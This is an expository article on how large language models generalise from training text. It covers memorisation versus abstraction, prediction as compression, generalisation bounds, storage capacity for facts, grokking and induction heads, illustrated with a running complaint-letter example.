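# How Language Models Generalise from Their Training Texts, and Where the Abstraction Fails

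## What it means for a language model to generalise

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train the network on an enormous body of writing, and people then give it requests that appear nowhere in that writing. When a model performs well on such requests, researchers say it generalises. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about how far this ability reaches and what kind of ability it is.

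### How developers train a model

Software cuts every text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a vocabulary that developers fix in advance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models whose training data is public. The five larger ones share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has only 64,256, so the same text breaks into more tokens.

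Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Suppose a training text contains the words "the kettle stopped working", and the model, after the first three words, gives "working" a probability of 0.01. Training imposes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Here the penalty is about 4.6; if the probability had been 0.5, it would have been about 0.7. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights. They are all it keeps from training, and it cannot consult the texts afterwards. To write, a model picks a token according to its computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats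 the calculation.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of this exercise on a vast scale. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The K2 Team also used software, including other language models, to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. So some of the human writing that a current model learned from may have reached it indirectly, through synthetic text.

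Post-training follows pretraining and shapes behaviour through examples to imitate, ratings by people or other models, or rewards for correct answers. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. Each version attempted tasks, a verifier scored the results, and training reinforced the successful attempts. The team then merged the versions into one model and finished by training it on demonstrations. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3, another model with public data, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 45 billion for post-training, less than one per cent as many. But a few billion tokens can change a good deal about how a model responds, so token counts are a crude measure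 of influence.

### A letter about a new product

Suppose a model's training text includes thousands of complaint letters. A customer asks the model to write one about a heated plant pot that switched itself off overnight. Two orchids died, and the customer wants a refund. The pot went on sale last week, and nobody has written about it.

The model needs to take from the old letters their general shape (what the customer bought, what went wrong, what the customer wants) and a suitable tone. It also needs the relation that defines a complaint, in which the fault caused the loss and the loss is the reason for the remedy. It has to apply that relation to the right things, since the customer bought the pot and lost the orchids.

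The old letters are full of cracked screens, order numbers, delivery dates and promises of a refund within thirty days, and the model must leave these out of a letter about this pot unless the customer mentions them. It also shouldn't threaten legal action merely because many angry customers did, since this customer may like the shop and want to go on buying plants there.

### Memorisation, generalisation and abstraction

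A language model generalises when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data, and memorises when it stores particular training passages or facts so that it can reproduce them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader working definition of generalisation as the successful transfer of representations, knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. It distinguishes six kinds, including transfer to new combinations of known elements, to new tasks and to new subject areas. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so saying that a model "generalises" is not very informative without specifying the kind.

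*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats memorisation and generalisation as opposite ends of a scale. A lookup table, which records every case separately and grows with the data, is at the memorisation end, and a short rule from which the cases follow is at the other. In Freeborn's example, Tycho Brahe's observations let him list where Mars had been and estimate its positions in between, whereas Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Most real systems fall between the two ends, and a single system can contain some memorised material alongside broadly useful rules.

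It is hard to tell from an answer whether a model memorised it or generalised. A model that correctly gives the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can add two numbers without having seen the sum before, and that people can get a model to produce almost any string. They therefore define memorisation and generalisation by what the weights contain. Unintended memorisation is information about one dataset, while generalisation is information about the process that generated the data. A model trained on the complaint letters would be memorising if it retained Mrs Smith's order number, and generalising if it retained how people complain.

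Memorisation and generalisation can also share internal connections. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared the connections that models used to reproduce noisy training examples they had memorised with those they used to solve clean problems. The connections used for clean problems appeared to be a subset of those used for the memorised examples. In those experiments at least, the models memorised by building on their general method.

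Abstraction is what lets a stored pattern reach beyond the cases that produced it. An abstraction is a representation that treats different cases alike by ignoring some of their differences. How much it ignores can vary, as the letter about the plant pot shows:

- **Copying a sentence.** The model opens with "I am writing to express my disappointment", word for word as in many old letters. It ignores no differences within the sentence.
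- **Filling a template.** It writes "I bought a heated plant pot last week and it has already failed". The frame is old, and the product and the fault are slots that take new words.
- **Following a grammatical rule.** In "the pots that I bought last week switch themselves off", the verb agrees with "pots", several words back, although "week" stands right beside it. The rule covers any noun, including one that a manufacturer invented yesterday.
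- **Applying a method.** The shop has already refunded half the price of the pot. The model works out what is still owing, adds the cost of the orchids and asks for that sum. No old letter need resemble this one in its words or figures, only in how the problem is set up.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns as ranging from the concrete, such as which word tends to follow which, to the abstract, with no sharp boundary between them. Since a grammatical rule is also a pattern, calling what a model does "pattern matching" tells us very little about how abstract the patterns it has learned are.

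*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes a demanding standard from cognitive science, under which abstraction is complete when a relation works the same way whatever fills its roles. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, so the two questions should be equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan gave problems of this sort to 142 people and 46 language models. People were right 64 per cent of the time when the object was distant, like a city, and 58 per cent when it was near, like a painting. The model that matched human answers best, gemma-4-12b, also did worse with near objects. Some stronger models were much more accurate than people overall (DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 per cent, against a human average of 71), but their answers resembled human ones less. The gap between cities and paintings is modest,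 but it means that people also fail the standard, which makes it awkward as a test of whether abstraction is present at all.

An abstraction can also ignore differences that matter. Hupkes and colleagues describe models that had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The models could often find the right answer from the second sentence alone, because in the training data a word such as "not" tended to accompany contradictions. This general rule worked on new examples from the same collection, but it reflected how that collection was made, and such models did poorly on other collections. A complaint-writing model could go wrong in the same way by treating every complaint as a demand for a refund.

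### New inputs of a familiar kind, and of another kind

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it trained on and how often each kind appeared. A letter about the heated plant pot is new, but it is of a kind found in the training data, an ordinary English complaint about a household object. Inputs of other kinds are out of distribution. A complaint in a language invented this morning would be out of distribution, and a claim under a law passed after training ended might be too.

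For decades, researchers usually tested generalisation by shuffling a collection of examples, training a model on one part and testing it on the rest. The test examples were therefore of the same kind as the training examples, and success was little evidence of how the model would handle inputs from elsewhere. Freeborn retells an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a network to return whatever number it received. The network handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. A person who had grasped the rule "give back the same number" would apply it to odd numbers too, but for this network they were a different kind of input.

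Whether an input counts as familiar depends on how we sort inputs into kinds, and researchers disagree about this. Under one definition, an input is within the training range if it lies inside the smallest convex region that encloses all the training points. Freeborn reports Balestriero and colleagues' finding that almost every new input falls outside that region once data has more than about a hundred dimensions, so by this definition models leave their training range nearly all the time. François Chollet instead measures distance along the much narrower surface on which natural data tends to lie, and by that measure most successful predictions fall between familiar examples. Freeborn thinks both views are probably right, and the two definitions answer different questions.

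When a model is trained in stages, an input can be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar to another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define "out of distribution" separately for each stage. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but not from the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails on it, the model may well have the knowledge it needs but have misunderstood the request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can also look robust because a test resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or hidden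 assumptions shift. The customer who wants to stay on good terms with the shop is a small example, since the request may look just like thousands of others.

### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing what was in the training data, and often nobody outside the company does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

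Secrecy bites even on very simple experiments. Psychologists have long tested whether children know a grammatical rule by giving them a made-up noun, such as "wug", and asking for the plural. Hupkes and colleagues note that the same test is hard to interpret for a large language model, because without the training data no one can confirm that the model has never met the word. ("Wug" itself, after decades in textbooks, would be a poor choice.)

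Open training data helps less than one might hope, because reworded test questions are hard to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a one per cent sample of its pretraining data for items that were worded differently from a test question but whose solution would also solve it. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a test built from programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The standard filters look for shared strings of text, and the best of those they tried removed only 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs.

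Such near-copies affect scores. When the same researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. They call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to unseen items of the same test but not to related tests. Their related test for MuSR showed no gain, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on it from the start. The rise on the other half is still a warning, because the training had prepared the model for those questions even though it had not seen them.

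The plant pot raises the same doubt. Its launch date guarantees that no training text names it, but the training texts could still include an old letter about a heated seed tray that failed overnight and killed some tomatoes. The model would then have little to do beyond changing the nouns. To avoid this problem, researchers often create small, controlled sets of training texts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, then tested on stories with mistakes added. The researchers could be confident that the errors were new to the model, but it was far simpler than the models people use.

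### The two-part objection

Some critics hold that language models only copy. The phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, has become shorthand for this view. Zimmerman and colleagues formulate a strong version of it, in which relatively superficial regularities, such as which tokens occur together, are enough to explain everything a model does. Experiments can test that claim directly. Another objection is that even if the letter about the plant pot is new, grammatical and apt, the model produced it with the wrong sort of abstraction.

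This objection combines two ideas. The first is Durt's argument, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, that training abstracts general patterns from the words around other words, while a text's meaning depends on its whole situation, including who wrote it, to whom and why. Durt explicitly denies that this makes models mere parrots. The second idea concerns interpretation, which is deciding what a text means in a given situation, where more than one reading may be defensible. In *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) argues that understanding in this sense belongs only to people who are situated in a particular history and accountable for their readings. On this view, a model's output is a candidate reading that a person still has to judge.

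Neither writer draws the full conclusion below. Durt thinks that models make up for missing context remarkably well, and Razeghi proposes ways to use them in interpretive work. Put together and pressed as far as they will go, the two lines give this argument:

1. Training detaches patterns of language from the contexts that gave the texts their meaning.
2. Interpretation needs human judgement, which the process of forming and applying those patterns disregards.
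3. Therefore a model's abstraction is limited in kind, and more text or a larger network would extend its reach without supplying what it lacks.

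## Why training favours shared rules over stored examples

Training penalises a language model only for poor predictions of the next token, so a model could in principle lower that penalty by storing its texts word for word. The standard explanation for why models learn patterns instead comes from information theory. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and a rule that covers many cases is usually shorter than a list of them.

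### Prediction as compression

Researchers call the average penalty cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2) + … + log₂ p(token N)]

where each p is the model's probability for that token, given the tokens before it. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. A token that the model rated at one half costs 1 bit, and a token that it rated at one in a hundred costs about 6.6. (The penalties of 0.7 and 4.6 in the kettle example are the same quantities in natural logarithms.)

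These bits are the same unit used to measure file size. A standard technique called arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress a text, giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The length of the compressed file is almost exactly the sum of the penalties, so halving the loss halves the file's length. Morris and colleagues trace the connection to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who observed in 1950 that a more accurate model of English compresses text into fewer bits.

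Unpacking the file also requires the model, so the model's size has to be counted too. Otherwise a model that had stored the whole text in its weights could give every token a probability of 1 and shrink the file to nothing. One way to count both is prequential coding, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Requential Coding*. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender compresses a first batch of text, both models train on it, and the sender uses the improved predictions to compress the next batch. This repeats until the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent is the area under the training loss curve.

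Ordinary pretraining resembles this procedure as long as each text appears only once, because the model has to predict each batch before it trains on it. What it kept from earlier batches helps only if it recurs in later ones. Storing the ten-digit order number in Mrs Smith's complaint saves 33 bits only if her letter turns up again. Learning that complaints usually explain the fault before they ask for money might save only 1 bit per letter, but that adds up to 100,000 bits over 100,000 letters. Each update still fits the model only to the batch just seen, so the model will store some particulars too. Later updates reinforce whatever recurs and can overwrite the rest.

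Addition shows how much less space a rule can take than stored examples. There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible answers. Storing one answer takes about 7.6 bits, so a table of all the sums takes about 76,000 bits. Using a single entry for 31 + 46 and 46 + 31, and for every other such pair, nearly halves this. The school method of adding in columns needs only the 100 sums of two single digits, at about 4.2 bits each, and instructions for lining up the columns and carrying. If we allow a generous 1,000 bits in all, the method is about 76 times shorter than the full table, and it also works for sums the table does not contain, such as 347 + 585.

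The exact amount of space saved by storing a rule instead of examples depends on the language used to write the rule. It is harder to determine how much of a neural network's capacity a rule takes up, and much of the research in this area is an attempt to measure this.

### What a short description guarantees

A short description also makes it less likely that a model fits its training data by luck. Statisticians express this as a generalisation bound, which Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define as an upper limit on the true loss that holds with high probability. For a model whose description takes L bits, and for N training examples drawn independently from one source, a common version is

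expected loss ≤ training loss + B × √[(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

Expected loss is the average loss on new examples from the same source. B is the largest possible loss on a single example, and δ is the probability, fixed in advance, that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with one model, fixed before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that N random examples make this model look better than it is by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²/B²). But training chooses a model after seeing the data, and among a huge number of candidates some will look good by accident. So the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among the candidates, giving δ × 2^(−L) to a candidate with a description of L bits. As long as no description forms the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting this bound equal to the candidate's share and solving for ε gives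 the square-root term. Because few descriptions are short, there are few chances for a model with a short description to look good by accident.

If a model compresses to 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) and trains on 10¹² independent examples, its expected loss on new examples can exceed its training loss by at most about 0.019B. With 10⁹ examples, the limit is about 0.59B. The choice of δ hardly affects these figures.

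For a smaller case, suppose a model trains on 5,000 of the sums, drawn at random, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a 1,000-bit rule gets them all right, the bound guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, an error rate of at most 26 per cent on sums from the same range. A stored table of the training sums takes tens of thousands of bits, which makes the extra term greater than 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing and is called "vacuous". The bound is also loose for the rule, whose true error rate is zero.

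To apply the formula to language models, the loss must have a maximum, B. Cross-entropy has none, because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) follows earlier work in blending the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, no token's probability can then fall below α/V, so B is log₂(V/α). For the 250,624-token vocabulary of the larger K2-Horizon models and an α of one per cent, B is about 24.6 bits. The margin of 0.019B is then roughly half a bit per token, while 0.59B is more than 14 bits, not far below the 18-bit loss from uniform guessing.

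The formula also requires independent examples, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other. After "the kettle stopped", for instance, "working" is no surprise. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal cut the text into sequences, sample these at random and treat each sequence as one example. A trillion tokens in sequences of a thousand make only a billion examples, which weakens the guarantee from the comfortable figure above to the nearly useless one. Qiu and colleagues instead use a bound designed for successive tokens. It guarantees that the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, where C is roughly L × ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens and Σ measures how much the losses vary. This bound shrinks as the description gets shorter relative to the training text.

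The description of a large network has usually been far too long. Developers can round a model's weights to about 4 bits each with little damage, but the resulting code still grows with every added weight, however little that weight contributes. Qiu and colleagues propose requential coding, which uses bits only for what a model learns. A student model generates many candidate training texts, and a teacher model that trains on real text selects which of them the student will learn from. Anyone with the student and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so the code needs to record only the selections, which takes bits only to the extent that the teacher and student disagree.

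Codes of this kind take about 1 bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the most from a fixed amount of computation. The bound they give on a model's loss on new text also improves with model size. When the training text was held at 2 billion tokens, the bound improved in step with the actual loss. It also improved when models were trained on 20 tokens per weight, because larger models needed fewer bits per weight. Larger models even needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a model has stored.

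In the same measurement, the code was short for random strings, which contain plenty of information but nothing to learn, and for repetitive strings, which contain little information and little to learn. It was much longer for images and longest for text, which suggests that text is unusually rich in patterns a network can learn.

The bound applies only to the student, which imitates a normally trained model, and part of the advantage of larger models may come from the extra computation that goes into coding them. A test on fresh text gives a tighter figure for how well a finished model predicts, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge of their own bound. These bounds are useful because they tie performance on new text to the compactness of what a model has learned.

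These bounds also cover only new examples from the training distribution. A tight bound for the complaint-writing model would guarantee good average predictions on more letters like the old ones, but not on claims under a law passed last month. A short description can also be wrong. The shortcut that Hupkes and colleagues describe, in which "not" signals a contradiction, is a very short rule, and it would have had an excellent bound for its own collection of examples.

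### Facts that no rule supplies

Some information can't be compressed into a shared rule. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year USTC Hackergame, a Chinese university's hacking contest, began, which was 2014. A model can't work out that year by reasoning. General knowledge narrows it down a little, since most institutions date from between 1500 and 2025, but choosing among some 500 years still takes about 9 bits. The model has to store those bits, find the year in its prompt or guess. In the letter about the plant pot, shared patterns can supply the grammar and the structure of a complaint, but not the address of the shop's head office.

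Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, distinguish three things a model can retain from its data: rules, facts that the rules do not determine, and a record of which examples were in the training set. Only the record is unnecessary, but all three take up the model's limited capacity, so a model can learn the rules perfectly and still have too little left for the facts.

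Xu and colleagues also prove a limit for an idealised case in which true claims have no pattern, plausible false ones vastly outnumber them, and the model has seen every true claim in training. If the model's confidence scores contain b bits of information per fact and it accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^(−b) of the false ones. That is about 3 per cent at 5 bits and 0.1 per cent at 10. A stricter threshold can lower this fraction only if the model also rejects some true claims. They call this error unwanted generalisation, because the model's confidence spreads from facts it saw to claims that only resemble them. Generalising helps a model write about an unfamiliar object, such as a new plant pot, but it can also lead the model to invent a fact, such as a founding date.

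Estimates of how much a network can store vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated 2 bits per weight from models trained on artificial facts. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined by the paper's estimate. Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on random strings, which offer no rule to learn. As the datasets grew, the models stored more, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the added precision did not go into storage.

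Such figures depend heavily on training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, note that the estimate of 2 bits applies to facts a model has seen 1,000 times, and that it was only 1 bit after 100 exposures. They trained their own networks for much longer, with up to 40,000 passes over as many as 49,920 random facts, and tuned the training settings for each model size. The width needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, far better than earlier experiments suggested. However, this measure leaves out the table that holds an entry for each word in the vocabulary. The vocabulary grew with the number of facts, so the table grew too and added storage that was not counted. When the facts followed a pattern (if A is related to B, then B is related to A), the networks used it to store more facts.

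Even by rough estimates, the largest K2-Horizon model is too small to have stored most of its training text. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold between 0.8 and 1.4 trillion bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 15.1 trillion training tokens. The per-weight estimates are extrapolated from much smaller networks, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor to change this conclusion. The model could still have stored passages that occurred often.

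Li tested the difference between facts and skills on existing models, using 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. Newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size. But on reasoning tests, a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. Developers have evidently found ways to fit skills, but not obscure facts, into fewer weights.

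The relation with model size is probably somewhat weaker than it looks, because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered. That filter alone should not produce the lack of progress over time. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training data.

### Why larger models learn rarer patterns

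Rare rules, like rare facts, compete for a network's limited capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 numerical tasks, some common and some rare. In their analysis, the value of a feature (something the network can represent about its input) is how often it is needed multiplied by how much it reduces the loss. A network with capacity for 50 features ends up with the 50 most valuable. Even the smaller networks could have learned any one of the tasks if trained on it alone, but they failed at the rare tasks in the mixture because the common ones took up their capacity.

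Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and then supplied a batch of it. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it when training on the common tasks resumed, while wide networks retained what they had learned and added to it with later batches. The wide networks had already learned the common tasks so well that further training on them hardly changed the weights, so it did not erase the rare task. They found the same pattern when they mixed invented tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

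Training favours shared rules only to the extent that they reduce prediction error, and a common association can keep a model from learning a rare rule. For example, most complaint letters demand a refund, but the few from customers who want to stay on good terms with the shop may not. A small model may learn that complaints come with refund demands and never properly learn the exception, although its training text contains both and it could represent either.

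### How rules form during training

Researchers can test a network repeatedly during training to see whether it stores examples before it finds rules. That order became well known through grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Small networks trained on part of an arithmetic table soon answered every training question correctly but failed on the rest of the table. After much more training on the same questions, they began to answer the rest correctly too.

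*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) shows that this sequence depends on the size of the network. Song and Ye used division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 7 hours, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which wraps around to 3. A clock with 113 hours has 12,656 such divisions. They trained two-layer versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models, on half of these divisions. Storing the answers to that half as a table would take about 43,000 bits.

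The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the rest. Somewhat larger ones got both right at about the same time, even when they had the capacity to store the whole table. Only the larger networks grokked, memorising the training half first and getting the rest right later. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the answers and finding the rule. They timed memorisation separately, using random answers that no rule could predict, and found that the time depends on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. By their fitted formula, a network memorises data that fills a tenth of its capacity in about 37 passes, and data that fills half of it in about 3,100. A large network therefore finishes memorising before it finds the rule, while a smaller one finds the rule first.

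The measurements locate the start of grokking only approximately, with a consistent offset, but the account made a successful prediction. A bigger clock needs a longer table, and the formulas implied that no network would grok consistently on a clock of more than about 168 hours. At 197 and 199 hours, no network size tested grokked in all ten runs. Grokking, then, happens when storing the table takes little of the network's capacity, unlike storing the trillions of tokens a language model is trained on.

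Researchers still disagree about whether language models memorise or generalise first. Morris and colleagues report that models trained on real text memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. One theory they mention is that a full model has to share information between examples to save space. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, find that very small transformers generalise before they memorise. They invented a language with 60 words in six categories and a fixed order for the categories. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a six-word sentence, while one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9 and can go lower only for sentences it has memorised.

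Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode familiar sentences and unseen grammatical ones fell together towards 20.9, so the models were learning categories from the start. Much later, the two larger models began to memorise at the expense of the grammar, needing fewer than 20.9 bits for familiar sentences but more bits than before for unseen ones. The disagreement may come partly from what each group measured. Morris and colleagues mainly compare models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas the invented-language study follows single models through up to a million steps on a small dataset. Training on text that repeats so often eventually favours memorisation. Qiu and colleagues find something similar for language models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Their bound was tightest after about one pass and then loosened.

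Linguists have long debated whether children first store particular phrases and later generalise from them, or form abstract categories early. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied the same question in GPT-2 small, a model with about 125 million weights, using real English words and 450 snapshots from its training. They gave the model sentences that broke off after "to the". In one, a company gave away free burritos to the …, and in another, someone called Toby goes to the …. The next word should name a recipient after "give" and a place after "go". They compared the model's predictions for 35 verbs like "give" and 36 like "go".

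The two verb classes separated about 50 steps before the verbs within them began to differ. If the model had learned verb by verb, "give" and "sell" should have drifted apart first and come together later. In another pair of classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. A simple program that stored word counts for each verb showed individual differences first and classes later, as the phrase-first theory predicts. Fifty steps is a short lead in a run of 400,000, and the other pair showed no lead, so the safest conclusion is that differences between individual verbs did not come first.

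The categories were not fully general either. The model had to learn that in "the person that they sold the land to" the noun after "to" is missing because "person" has already filled the role. It learned this at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "sell". A linguist would call this one rule, but the model learned it in at least two parts. The study covers one model design and one language, although repeat runs gave the same order.

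### When a memorised association competes with a rule

A model can learn a rule and still not use it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested snapshots of two much larger models, OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B, which have 7 and 32 billion weights. In one set of experiments, the prompt contained 24 to 100 examples with their labels swapped, so that praise for a film was labelled "Negative" and criticism "Positive", followed by a new review to label. If the new review is glowing, a model that relies on what it memorised in pretraining will label it "Positive", while a model that learns the task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning, will label it "Negative".

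Across eight collections of texts, the models repeatedly switched between the two answers during pretraining. On long film reviews, the smaller models used the usual meaning throughout, whereas the larger ones often followed the prompt. Success on one collection did not reliably predict success on another. For example, the correlation across snapshots between results on short film reviews and results on long ones was only 0.43. Wen and colleagues suspect that longer reviews contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", which make the model more likely to return to its old associations.

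The sharpest swing came in a different test, where the prompt listed 32 easy arithmetic problems whose correct answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that broke the sequence, such as 68 − 62. A model that continues the sequence outputs 33, while one that does the subtraction outputs 6. OLMo3-32B answered the final problem correctly 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

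Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the swings. The same models performed steadily on ten ordinary datasets with correct labels, so the tests were not simply noisy. A single training step had almost no effect, and averaging five snapshots reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers propose that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. One experiment supports the claim about the text. Starting from the same snapshot of OLMo3-32B, they continued training on data chosen to encourage either sequence-copying or calculation, and in each case the model settled into the corresponding behaviour. With randomly chosen data, it kept switching.

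They describe sticking with the old labels as parrot-like and following the new ones as intelligent. That seems fair for arithmetic, since 68 − 62 has only one answer, but it is less clear for the reviews. A person who saw praise marked "Negative" 64 times might infer a new convention, or might conclude that someone had mixed up the columns. The first reading follows the pattern in the prompt, and the second follows how the language is normally used. Choosing between them depends on what the person who wrote the prompt seems to have wanted.

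The switching also affects later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training in mathematics to two snapshots, one taken at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one taken at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the earlier snapshot then scored 36.3 per cent and the later one 29.8. The difference had not been visible in the pretraining loss.

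## How the network applies a learned pattern to new input

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers a prompt, so a rule it learned in training has to work on combinations of tokens that were not in the training texts. Suppose the shop sells the heated plant pot as the Verdalux, an invented name that the software splits into "Verd" and "alux". No training text contains this name, but once it has appeared in the prompt, the model can correctly predict "alux" the next time "Verd" appears. Researchers have worked out in some detail how this happens and have found related mechanisms for more abstract patterns.

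### Attention and induction heads

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt, and every layer adds something to these vectors. Neurons process each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. Roughly speaking, the query describes the information that would be useful at that position, the key describes what the position contains, and the value is the content that the head can pass on. The head compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones to give each a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The head mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position's vector.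 Training fixes how the head computes queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the prompt.

Some attention heads continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls them induction heads and gives their basic rule: if A came before B earlier in the prompt, and A has now appeared again, predict B. As *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains, this takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt is "blick dax norp blick" and each word is one token:

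1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "dax" now records that "blick" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "blick" that matches positions where the preceding token was "blick". The best match is the position of "dax".
3. The induction head copies "dax" from that position, which makes "dax" more probable as the next token.

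The network can do this even if "blick" and "dax" never appeared together in training. The same steps produce "alux" after the second "Verd". The weights store a way to compare tokens and a way to copy them, and in principle both work for any pair in the vocabulary. A table of every possible pair would need about 63 billion entries for the vocabulary of the larger K2-Horizon models. The mechanism can also work outside the training distribution, as long as the earlier part of the prompt is a good guide to what follows.

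Matching a single token is often not enough to predict the next one. "San" might come before "Francisco" in one sentence and "Diego" in the next, and almost anything can follow "the". Researchers later found attention heads that match longer stretches of text.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether models depend on induction heads to predict artificial token sequences. The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted no better than chance, and a 3-billion-weight model did much worse than before, though still better than chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

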